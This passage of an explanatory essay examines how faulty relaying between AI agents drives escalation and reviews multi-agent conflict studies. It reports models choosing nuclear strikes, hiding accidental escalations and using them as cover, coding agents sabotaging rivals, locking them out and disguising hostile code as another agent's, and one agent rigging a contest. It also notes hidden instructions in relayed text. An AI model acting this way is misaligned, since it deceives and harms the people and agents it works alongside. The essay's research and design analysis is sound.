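A player can also watch for a cycle of retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a strategy called Omega Tit for Tat, which measures whether the two players are stuck taking turns to defect and cooperates once the measure passes a threshold. It was one of the two highest scorers in a later tournament run much like Axelrod's, in which plain tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. A firm that notices that each side's hostile acts always follow the other's could also cooperate to break the cycle, even if it doesn't know which report was false.

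These players see only each other's moves, so the supplier can't ask whether the other firm really stopped paying. Real firms can ask, so their position is better than the game suggests. But a firm that already feels wronged may phrase the question as an accusation, and if it goes through the relay that caused the trouble, the message may become even more hostile on the way.

### One report counted as two

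A recipient can weigh a report against what it already knew and how often the relay is wrong. Suppose a government puts the chance that a neighbour will attack in a given month at 2%. Its relay reports 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 5% of the months without a threat.

In 1,000 such months there would be 20 real threats, of which the relay would report 18. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 months. Of the 67 reports, 18 would be true, so a single report raises the chance of attack to 27%. Many people would guess a much higher figure because the relay catches nine threats in ten. They overlook how many quiet months could produce a false alarm.

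The calculation is easier to extend with odds. A report is 18 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't (90% divided by 5%), so receiving one multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, from 2:98 to 36:98.

Later that day, a second official brings the same warning. If the two reports were independent, the second would multiply the odds by another 18, to 648:98, and the chance of attack would be 87%. But suppose the second official has only read the first report. A copy is equally likely whether the original was right or wrong, so it multiplies the odds by one. The chance is still 27%, although the government now has two documents and feels much surer. If it also counted a third copy as an independent report, it would put the chance at 99%.

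Two reports are often related without being copies. For example, a second relay might still pick up 90% of real threats but share some sources with the first, so that when the first raises a false alarm, the second does too half the time. Its agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.8 (90% divided by 50%), which raises the chance of attack to 40%. It helps to ask how likely a confirmation would have been if the first report were false.

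Agents in a network can easily make this mistake, because a claim relayed through several of them may come back in different words and under different names. Doug and Mira made it when they took each other's agreement as confirmation. A provenance record would help by showing that two reports had one origin.

The recipient's starting belief matters as much as the report. A government that already put the chance of attack at 20% would raise that to 82% after one report, even without double counting. A recipient that has been through one quarrel starts with a higher estimate, so it is easier to push into another.

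### Two parties that each fear the other

A belief becomes dangerous when it changes what the recipient does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, beliefs make no difference, because defecting always scores higher. In many confrontations, though, neither side wants to fight unless the other is about to. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 points to each side, striking a restrained opponent is worth 3, a fight in which both strike is worth 1, and holding back while the other strikes is worth 0. If a is the chance that the other side will strike, restraint averages 4(1 − a) points and striking averages 3(1 − a) + a. Restraint is better when a is below one half.

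A government with these preferences holds back at 27% and attacks at 87%. In the example above, a photocopy accounts for the whole difference between the two figures. If the neighbour has the same preferences and sees the preparations, it will attack too, with an accurate report to justify it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a game of this type in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when defensive measures look the same as offensive ones and when striking first brings an advantage. Both conditions can apply to a commercial dispute. Demanding payment in advance protects a supplier from a customer that may not pay, but a supplier trying to exploit a customer would make the same demand. The first firm to freeze credit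 or cancel a contract usually loses less than the second.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis had described how such fears can feed on each other, in what he called the spiral model. Each side knows that its own intentions are defensive and assumes that the other side knows it too. When the other side responds with precautions of its own, it seems to have no innocent reason for them, so it must be hostile. Jervis also observed that decision makers tend to see the other side's behaviour as more planned and centralised than it is. A recipient with this habit will read a word that a relay changed by chance as a deliberate choice by the origin's leadership. (He was writing about people, and language models in conflict games may have habits of their own.)

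Tit-for-tat players only match each other, but in a spiral the responses grow, which can happen even if both sides are trying to calm things down. Suppose each firm answers with 90% of the harm it believes it has suffered. If both are well informed, the harm falls to about a third of its original level after ten responses. If the relay exaggerates each injury by 20%, each firm still believes it is showing restraint, but every response is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as severe as the last, and after ten responses the harm has more than doubled.

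The chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara studied mostly toned down strong language, so a model might calm an angry exchange. It would do less about harm that the recipient can see for itself, such as a frozen account or a lorry that never arrives.

### Quarrels that an accurate relay would not prevent

Some parties fight because they want incompatible things. Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which one side is aggressive and treats every concession as a sign of weakness. The usual example of a spiral is Europe before 1914, and the usual example of failed deterrence is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s. The first example is disputed, since some historians hold that German leaders wanted a war in 1914 or at least willingly risked one. The two models recommend opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened opponent but encourages an aggressive one, while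 a threat provokes a frightened opponent and deters an aggressive one.

A perfect relay cannot prevent conflict if the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each gains by defecting even when it knows exactly what the other will do. The French cabinet in 1870 had Benedetti's full account of the meeting at Ems and went to war anyway. If the buyer has found a cheaper supplier and is using invoice 114 as an excuse to leave, delivering its messages accurately will not save the contract, but it will let the supplier find out sooner and offer the production slot to somebody else.

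This objection limits how much conflict we should blame on relays, but relay errors can still do harm. Most disputes mix real differences with mistaken beliefs about how far the other side will go. The buyer and the supplier do disagree about an invoice, but the disputed amount is worth far less to either of them than the deliveries they stop over it. Without the false report, they would have only a small argument about money.

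The firms could test which kind of quarrel they are in by comparing what each sent with what the other received. If the texts differ and the anger subsides, the relay was probably at fault. The test works best before retaliation has given both firms real losses to recover, so it helps to pause before acting.

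## What experiments show about escalation between AI agents

Researchers can predict how a false report will affect a tit-for-tat player because it follows one fixed rule. Language models follow no such rule, so researchers have to test how they respond to a hostile act. Since 2024, several teams have put models in charge of imaginary countries, had them play simple war games, or had them work on the same computer. The teams recorded how often the models fought and, in some cases, how the fights ended.

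### Eight imaginary countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of escalation between AI agents. Eight agents each led a fictional country named after a colour, with a history loosely based on a real country's. Some countries wanted to change the world order and others to keep it. On each of 14 simulated days, each agent wrote down its private reasoning and then took up to three actions, ranging from negotiating a trade deal to launching a nuclear strike. It could also send any number of private or public messages. Some simulations began in a peaceful world, and others just after an invasion or a cyberattack.

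In each simulation, the same model controlled all eight countries. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models helpful and cautious. To compare simulations, they sorted the countries' actions by severity and used them to calculate an escalation score.

All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation began in peace. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to build up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. In their private reasoning, the models sometimes justified violence as deterrence or as a way to strike first.

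The simulation also contained something close to a relay. After each day, a separate model summarised the consequences of everyone's actions, and the agents read its summary before their next move. Most agents also saw a list of past actions, but the raw GPT-4 had room for less text, so its agents had only the summaries. If a summary had described a military exercise as a threat, the agents for all eight countries would have read the same mistake. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for every summary, so comparing their five models does not show how much of the escalation came from the summaries' wording.

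The simulation used eight copies of one model, so it is also weak evidence about how different models treat each other, and agents chose every hostile act in it. Later work mixed different models and included hostile acts that no agent had chosen.

### Accidents that nobody explained

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the opponent and forecast its next move. They then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged in severity from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.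 The side that took the harsher action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won.

Payne also added accidents. When a player chose an action on the nuclear part of the ladder, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, the program sometimes replaced it with one up to three rungs higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The affected player learned that the escalation was an accident, but the opponent saw only the harsher action.

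Forty-six accidents occurred across 18 of the 21 games. The affected players had a public channel, and their instructions prompted them to consider using it to explain. None of them ever told an opponent that an act had been unintended, so the games cannot show whether an opponent would have believed such an explanation.

Some players looked for ways to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini concluded that its opponent now saw it as more reckless than it was, and planned to use that reputation to hold on to its gains. Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for a nuclear move it already intended to make. Payne suggests that the models may have judged ambiguity to be in their interest, or that it may not occur to them to explain an accident.

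Under the rules, one side could gain territory only at the other's expense, so a player could benefit from being feared and had good reason to keep quiet. The buyer in the invoice dispute, by contrast, gains nothing if the supplier is frightened into giving away its production slot. Even a player that wanted to explain would have struggled to be believed, because one that had attacked on purpose could have made the same excuse. Galtieri ignored Haig's warning for a similar reason.

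Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of attributing others' actions to their character and overlooking their circumstances.

That verdict is somewhat unfair to the models, because players often deliberately went further than they had announced. Claude did so in well over half of its more severe actions. Payne's figures imply that about 105 of some 650 choices overshot the announced level by at least 50 points, on a scale that runs to 1,000. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, nearly 60 of these overshoots were deliberate, so a player that saw one and suspected intent would have been right more often than not. But up to 44% of these overshoots could have been accidents, and the models did not consider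 that possibility in the passages Payne quotes.

GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war because of an accident. In one game, it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one rung below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several smaller strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program moved it up three rungs to an attack on the enemy's capital and population. A few of the paper's footnotes describe these wars as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text and the appendix both attribute them to accidents. Both accidents happened on the last turn of the game, too late for an explanation to help.

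Models that recognised the danger sometimes escalated anyway. In one game, Claude described both sides as trapped in a spiral of misread defensive moves, much as Jervis would have, and held back. In another, it called the situation an extremely dangerous spiral but then launched a series of nuclear strikes, arguing that every rival would see a retreat as weakness.

Payne studied implementation errors, in the terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strikes really happened, and the side that launched them knew at once that something had gone wrong but said nothing. A faulty relay instead causes a perception error, which is easier to undo but harder to notice. The buyer has not paused any orders, so the supplier could still return to normal if it learned the truth. But the buyer thinks it sent a polite note, so it doesn't know there is anything to explain.

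The players always received each other's announcements unaltered. Each player saw a record of what its opponent had announced and done over the past five turns, and the program marked large differences between the two. If a relay had softened the announcements, a player that gave an honest warning and then acted on it would have looked dishonest in that record.

### Fewer wars before anyone had read a message

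In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) designed a simpler game to test whether talking prevents wars in the first place. Two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. Games last at most ten periods, but the agents do not know that.

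Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. One version let the agents write messages on a public log, another added a third player, and another told the agents the game would last exactly ten periods. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played every version 20 times, 320 games in all. The last column of the table is derived from Chupilkin's counts of how many agents attacked when each war broke out.

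| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period | Share of agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, no messages, unknown end | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 | 49% |
| With public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 | 26% |
| With a third player | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 | 62% |
| With a known end | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 | 83% |

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by letting agents signal their intentions and reciprocate, but the timing of the wars suggests a different explanation. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and by then 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messaging had begun. Reading messages therefore can't explain why immediate wars dropped from 51 without messaging to 33 with it. Agents may have been more willing to risk a peaceful opening because they knew they could talk afterwards, or because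 they knew their words would go on a public record.

If peace held through the first period, messages made almost no difference afterwards. Peace lasted to the end in 46 of 47 such games with messages and in 28 of 29 without them. A relay that garbled every message could have caused at most one of the 34 wars. Garbled messages might have broken the peace in some of the other 46 games, but Chupilkin's experiment included none.

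The effect of messages also varied widely between models. With messages, GPT-5 Mini's war rate fell from 75% to 30% and Gemini's from 90% to 50%, while GPT-5's fell only from 95% to 90%. Sonnet never attacked, with or without messages. Communication can even help agents coordinate on a bad strategy. In another repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic found that agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

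In Chupilkin's experiment, adding a third player made war more likely for two reasons. There were more agents who might attack, and each agent was also more likely to do so (62%, compared with 49% with two players). In their private reasoning, agents expressed more concern about being attacked first. A relay is also a third agent, but adding one may not have the same effect because, unlike Chupilkin's third player, a mediator that only carries messages cannot start a war.

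When the agents knew when the game would end, war broke out in every game, and three-quarters of these wars began immediately. In the last period, there is no future cooperation to protect, so each agent's best move is to attack. If both agents expect this, they have nothing to lose by attacking one period earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Several models wrote out this argument step by step.

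Deadlines had a similar effect in Payne's games. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its typical peak escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to threatening to destroy cities. If this carries over to ordinary disputes, an invented deadline could be one of the more dangerous errors a relay can make. For example, a buyer might write only that it hopes to settle matters soon, and the relay might turn this into "This is the last order we will place before Friday", which gives the supplier less reason to be generous.

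### The same words under another name

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compared games that AI agents played with and without messages. Cheap talk is an economists' term for messages that don't affect the payoffs and aren't binding. Four small models from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families played four games, in which the players' interests ranged from conflicting to fully aligned. The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business matter or as international relations. For each combination of model, game and description, 100 pairs of agents played ten rounds without messages, and another 100 pairs exchanged one sentence each before every round, including the first, for a total of 19,200 ten-round games.

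The researchers measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. On average, messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations, 71 became clearly steadier and five became clearly less steady. All five came from games described as social or team situations.

The researchers also found that messages made joint cooperation more common, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game. This result is more informative about conflict than the headline figure on steadiness, because an agent that defects in every round is perfectly steady.

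Much of the headline figure also comes from odd behaviour. Without messages, the Qwen and Granite agents changed their action in more than nine rounds out of ten, even in a game where one action was always better. Most of these pairs switched in step with each other, so the pattern only resembles a feud between two tit-for-tat players, who take turns to defect. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but only by 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon.

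In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message or the name attached to it. They then calculated from the model's action probabilities how much switching to expect. This is the most useful part of their work for studying relays. The table gives the results for Qwen, which responded most clearly to what its partner had written.

| What Qwen read before it chose | Expected switching, compared with no message |
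|---|---|
| Its partner's real message | 12.9 points lower |
| Its own message, under its partner's name | 13.1 points lower |
| Its partner's message, under its own name | 4.4 points lower |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 points lower |
| Irrelevant text, under its partner's name | 8.2 points higher |

The name on a message mattered a great deal. Qwen's own words reduced its switching as much as its partner's did, as long as they carried the partner's name. Irrelevant text also reduced Qwen's switching when it had no named sender, but under the partner's name it made all four models switch more than they did with no message. A relay creates much the same situation when it attributes a stray sentence to the wrong sender, as with the forged line about withheld payments.

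The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. The researchers compared a standard message about mutual benefit with one about putting oneself first. In Gemma, the effects of the two messages differed by 12 points in one direction after the partner had cooperated, and by 24 points in the other direction after it had defected. The same misquotation could therefore do different damage depending on whether the parties were cooperating or already in conflict.

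These replays show that a false name can change a model's next move. They do not show where that move would have led, because the researchers left the rest of each game unchanged. The researchers also measured only how steady the agents were, so an agent that became less steady after the false message may have become either more or less hostile.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents did real programming work. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model. They based it on behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use.

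An agent in this position sees repeated interference with its work, which could come from an attack, a fault or a colleague with different orders. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. They shut each other out of the machine, wrote programs that kept stopping their rivals' programs, and disguised hostile code as the work of another agent. The disguises made matters worse because an agent that identified its attacker by the name on the code would blame the wrong one.

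Anthropic sorted the fights into four outcomes: one agent locked the others out (force), all but one gave up (passivity), all three agreed to a truce, or time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time, and dozens of their fights were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours.

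Truces began when an agent realised that the others might be following orders of their own. It would leave them a note, in a text file or commit message, explaining the conflicting instructions and often apologising. The agents then removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly" and said its peers had acted with integrity.

Such a note offers an innocent explanation for everything that has happened. An agent that believes its rivals are malicious has good reason to expect another attack and strike first. Once it learns that they were told to use another language, it can expect them to stop if somebody changes their instructions. The agents could also support what they said, because the others could check whether the hostile programs were gone. In Payne's games, a player had no comparable way to prove that a strike was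 an accident.

Even with the note, the orders conflicted because the program could end up in only one language. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by holding a contest to see which version ran fastest. The agent that wanted Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and it warned itself not to be too obvious about it. The losing agents accepted the result gracefully and gave up on what their users had asked for. A supplier might object if its agent settled a dispute this way.

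Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but both Mythos models often locked out the other agents first and undid the lockouts later as part of a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating and can take forceful action more quickly. If something had delayed the explanation, the stronger model could have done more harm in the meantime.

Anthropic did not run a version in which the agents couldn't leave notes, so its results do not prove that talking caused the truces. A model more inclined to stop fighting may also be more inclined to write. The agents also read each other's exact words. A relay that shortened a note to "The other agent wants the program in Rust" would have kept the demand but dropped the explanation. Bismarck's version of the Ems telegram also left out the explanation.

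### What the prompts and rules contribute

The prompts gave these agents reasons to escalate from the start. In one of Payne's scenarios, the prompt told both players that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another said that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the end of their nation. The briefing for one side described the rival leader as erratic and dangerously willing to take risks.

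Payne answers that the same texts produced very different behaviour in different models, and that each model played both sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but much weaker evidence about the overall level of violence, because every game had a text of this sort. In addition, the side that showed more restraint lost territory under the game's rules. No player ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which Payne finds alarming, but this may partly reflect what the game rewarded.

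The five exceptions in the cheap-talk experiment suggest that the wording of a prompt can reverse a result. Chupilkin ran no alternative wordings, and argues that nobody can test them all because there is no defined population of prompts to sample from. He is right, but a few well-chosen changes would still help. His prompt announces "a repeated strategic game" and names one of the moves "ATTACK". The models' training data includes many textbooks in which such a game has a correct answer, and GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes justified an attack in textbook terms. A version in which the agents can cancel an order or keep buying would show whether the models reason the same way about a customer.

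Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, did not tell their agents about the simulation and said that their decisions would have real consequences. They still warn that their prompts probably affected the results. They also cite research from before language models, in which heavily computerised war games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The war game format may therefore account for some of the violence, whether the players are people or AI agents.

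None of the five experiments included human players for comparison. Payne cites a study that did, in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) presented a crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts. According to Payne, the models acted significantly more aggressively than the experts and were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

The models also change faster than the research. All the models Rivera and colleagues used are long out of date. Payne expected newer versions to replace his soon, and by August 2026 Anthropic was already testing Claude models several versions newer than Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 usually fought to the end or to a lockout, while Opus 4.8 usually settled within two hours. How often a model from 2024 or early 2026 went to war is therefore a poor forecast for an agent a company would use today. Newer models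 may still make the same kinds of mistake, however. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took accidents for hostility in Payne's games, and every model in the later programming experiment made a similar assumption at first.

Escalation could be less likely in a business dispute than in any of these settings, because the agents' owners can step in, contracts limit what each side may do, and firms usually hope to trade again. But a dispute could also be more dangerous because neither side can see the whole conversation. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can do harm outside a game, but not how often a badly relayed message would lead them to do so.

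### An experiment with a relay in the middle

None of these five experiments placed a relay between two parties, varied its errors and measured the resulting conflict. Rivera and colleagues used a summariser but did not vary it. Lorè and colleagues varied the messages but measured steadiness rather than conflict. The other three let the agents see each other's words or acts directly. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that models often read hostile intent into ambiguous acts, and some evidence that messages and the names on them affect what models do next. How much conflict a faulty relay adds has to be inferred from these results.

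Researchers could combine the existing designs to measure it. Two agents could play the buyer and the supplier, each with private instructions and choices such as paying, reassigning a slot or freezing credit. In some games, a program between them would alter one message by dropping the word "may", leaving out the offer to accept a credit note, adding a forged sentence or softening a final notice. In the comparison games, it would relay every message word for word.

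The experiment would also need games in which the relay reworded the message without changing its meaning. Irrelevant text alone changed Qwen's behaviour, so without these games, a difference between altered and exact messages might come from the new wording rather than the error. In half of the games, the researchers could show both sides the original text after the first hostile act. This would test whether an explanation still helps once the harm has begun, a question that Payne's work with silent players left open.

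Such a test would need many more games than most of these researchers ran. Suppose that 42.5% of the games with exact messages ended in conflict, as in Chupilkin's version with a public log. With 80 games in each group, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting an error's effect only if the error raised that rate by about 22 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 10 points with the same reliability would take almost 400 games in each group. A company whose relay handled thousands of complaints a year would care about a much smaller rise.

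## Designing the route a message takes

A firm cannot make a language model relay every message perfectly, but it can choose the route a message takes and what is sent with it. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the route matters by deliberately damaging messages between agents. The agents in each team shared a goal, and the researchers measured whether they finished their task, not whether they quarrelled. The results therefore show which routes keep information intact, but they are only indirect evidence about conflict.

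### A second path to the evidence

The 100 tasks included managing an online shop, answering questions about a discussion forum and repairing software. Each team used one of three models and one of three topologies. In the sequential topology, a planner instructed a worker, the worker gathered evidence, a verifier checked it and a final agent made the decision. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor instructed the worker and judged the evidence itself. The flat topology was the same as the sequential one, except that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the final agent.

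A program then interfered with a message by losing it, delivering it too late, replacing it with an outdated one, cutting part of its content or changing its meaning. Under these faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. Some tasks also required the delivered evidence to support the answer, so a team could give the right answer and still fail.

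The choice of faults explains much of the gap. Five of the six kinds in the main test affected evidence passing from the worker to the agent that checked it, and the flat team's extra line bypasses that link. Flat teams beat sequential ones by 66.5 percentage points when the program lost that evidence, but the difference was less than one point when it lost an instruction to the worker or an observation coming back from a website or tool. If losses occurred equally often on all three links, the flat teams' average advantage would be about 22 points, which is still large.

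The table shows how often teams running on DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at shop-management tasks after losing one message. It covers only tasks they could complete when nothing went wrong.

| Message lost | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the worker | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation from the shop's website | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence sent for checking | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

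In these tasks, a team that lost an observation could often look at the website again. Of the 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost one, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that received none failed. By the time the evidence was sent for checking, the agents had stopped looking at the website, so only a team with a second line could recover from losing it. In the forum, software and office tasks, agents never looked again, and every run that lost an instruction or an observation failed, whatever the topology.

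A second path also fails if the same fault affects both paths. In a small follow-up test with 18 runs per condition, no team succeeded when the program corrupted the evidence on every path. The recipient also has to use the intact copy. When the program cut part of the evidence on its way to the verifier, flat teams failed every software task, even though the complete version had also gone to the last agent.

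Partial messages are dangerous because the recipient can mistake them for complete ones. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the agents carry on without any immediate sign of trouble and the task later fails. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing and zero when the evidence never arrived or came too late. The extra line did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. The flat topology prevented so many of the obvious failures that silent ones made up over half of those that remained. A buyer's note that arrives without its offer to accept a credit note would fail silently.

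Changing the model helped much less than changing the route. In 1,408 matched cases, switching models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat topology rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. A model can't reason from evidence it never receives. However, the three models were not leading ones, and a stronger model might more often notice that evidence was missing and ask for it.

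### Another copy, or the source itself

Zhou and colleagues separately tested two remedies on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9% of them. Checking the evidence, and fetching it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent, fixed the other 32.1%. Neither remedy fixed any failure that the other did, because another copy of corrupted evidence contains the same corruption. A supplier that receives the forged sentence about withheld payments has to check it with the buyer, because asking the relay to resend it would only produce a second copy.

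Going back to the source every time is wasteful. Agents that went back only when the evidence failed a check made 15.4% fewer web requests on undamaged sequential runs than agents that always did, and 13.3% fewer on flat ones, with no loss of success. But this check looked for evidence that was missing or did not fit, so a complete and plausible forgery would pass. A firm therefore also needs to check messages that could lead it to do something drastic, even if they look fine.

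### When another agent helps

A common response to unreliable messages is to add an agent that reviews them. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves that no number of agents processing the same evidence can do better on average than one ideal decision maker who sees all of it. An extra stage helps only if it brings in new information, preserves information that another route would lose, or provides a check that does not repeat an earlier one.

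They measure the cost of relaying by comparing what an ideal reader would believe after seeing the original, π_H, with what the same reader would believe after seeing only the relayed message, π_M. If squared error is the measure of a bad prediction, the average loss is

E‖π_H − π_M‖².

Suppose that half of a buyer's notes read "may pause", and 20% of those lead to a pause, while the other half read "will pause", and 90% of those do. A relay delivers them all as "will pause". A supplier that knows the relay does this estimates a 55% chance of a pause each time, and its average loss is 2 × 0.35² = 0.245. A supplier that takes every note at face value estimates 90% each time. Its estimate is right for half the notes but far too high for the rest, so its average loss is 0.49, twice as much. Telling recipients how a relay distorts messages is therefore useful even if nobody can fix the relay.

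The delegation experiment in which accuracy collapsed over five stages was part of this work. It is a harsh test, because the first agent had to analyse a multiple-choice question without answering it and the later agents never saw the question. When three agents relayed probabilities for the four answers, accuracy on 50 questions was 75.2%, compared with 58.1% when they relayed prose. But the first agent in the probability version was passing on its answer, which the prose version forbade, so the comparison is weak evidence about the format itself. Probabilities can also hide everything that matters when each agent holds part of the evidence, as in Chu and Shen's example of the two connectors.

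The test of new information is more convincing. Access to a database of invented facts raised a model's accuracy on questions about them from 24.3% to 82.7%. Access to Wikipedia did not help with ordinary questions, most of which the model could already answer. In the invoice dispute, an agent that rereads the relay's summary adds nothing to the evidence, while one that opens the buyer's original note or the payment records does. (The proof concerns ideal reasoners. Real models overlook things, so a second reading of the same text may still catch a slip.)

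### Six changes to the route

| Change | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relay | Every relaying error | Forgeries, lies and the origin's own mistakes | Staff must read everything, and no mediator can help |
| Fewer hops | Errors at the hops removed | Errors at the hops that remain | Fewer specialists see the message |
| Exact text beside the summary | Lost hedges, omissions and softened warnings | Forgeries, and anything nobody reads | Attention and privacy |
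| Separate fields for words, interpretation and certainty | Blanks, and opinions that look like quotations | Wrong entries and words with two meanings | Time to design and fill in the form |
| Direct channel to the origin | Misreadings and most forgeries | Lies and bluffs | Delay, interruptions and some confidentiality |
| Pause or human check | Errors that come to light before anyone acts | Warnings too soft to prompt any action | Delay and attention, even when the message is true |

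Removing hops is usually the easiest improvement, and it also saves time. A single hop in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains preserved about half of the hedges. At that rate, a hedge's chance of reaching the recipient rises from a quarter to a half when two hops are cut to one. Removing the last relay preserves the wording completely, but it also removes the mediator, and some mediators prevent fights by withholding some of what was said.

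A firm that keeps its relay can attach the exact text of the original message. Similarly, the last agent in the flat teams received the worker's own evidence as well as the verifier's account. But exact text can contain hidden malicious instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, suggest paraphrasing messages between agents to break up such instructions. Paraphrasing could also remove qualifiers such as "may".

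The two pieces of advice are compatible if different readers get different versions. For material from the internet, Reid and colleagues describe an agent that reads the raw text but cannot act, and passes a paraphrase to agents that can. A supplier could do the same with messages from other firms and show the exact text to its staff. However, the paraphrase may not protect anyone's privacy. In research they cite, older models revealed private information in about 40% of meeting-summary tests, even when instructed to keep it private.

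Separate fields stop a relay from blending the buyer's words with its own opinion. They should also separate the buyer's certainty about its plans from the relay's certainty that it has understood them. If the buyer is unsure whether it will pause orders and the form has only one field for certainty, the relay might enter "high" because it is quite sure that it has understood the note, and the supplier might conclude that the pause is definite.

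Fields also make omissions visible. In the Australian report's example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request came as a form, the agent would find the airport and cabin class blank and request them. This works only if the system rejects incomplete forms. In one of Zhou and colleagues' forum tasks, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required fields.

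A recipient can misunderstand even a complete form. In another of the report's examples, a buyer's agent enters a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Zeng's finding that formats do not correct errors is consistent with this. Forms can also fail in ways that prose does not. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) describe a managing agent that sent structured data to a form that accepted only plain text.

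### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet leaders communicated through embassies, go-betweens and commercial telegraph companies. Nikita Khrushchev sent a long letter suggesting how to end the crisis, which took most of a day to reach Washington in full. Two days later, he had Moscow radio read out his acceptance of a settlement because that was quicker. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August.

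The Moscow-Washington hotline carried text between teleprinters. Writing gave each side time to think, left a record, and removed the risk of a misjudged tone of voice or an interpreter's mistake. Each government wrote in its own language, so the recipient's translators worked from the exact original. The governments also set up a backup radio link in case the cable broke.

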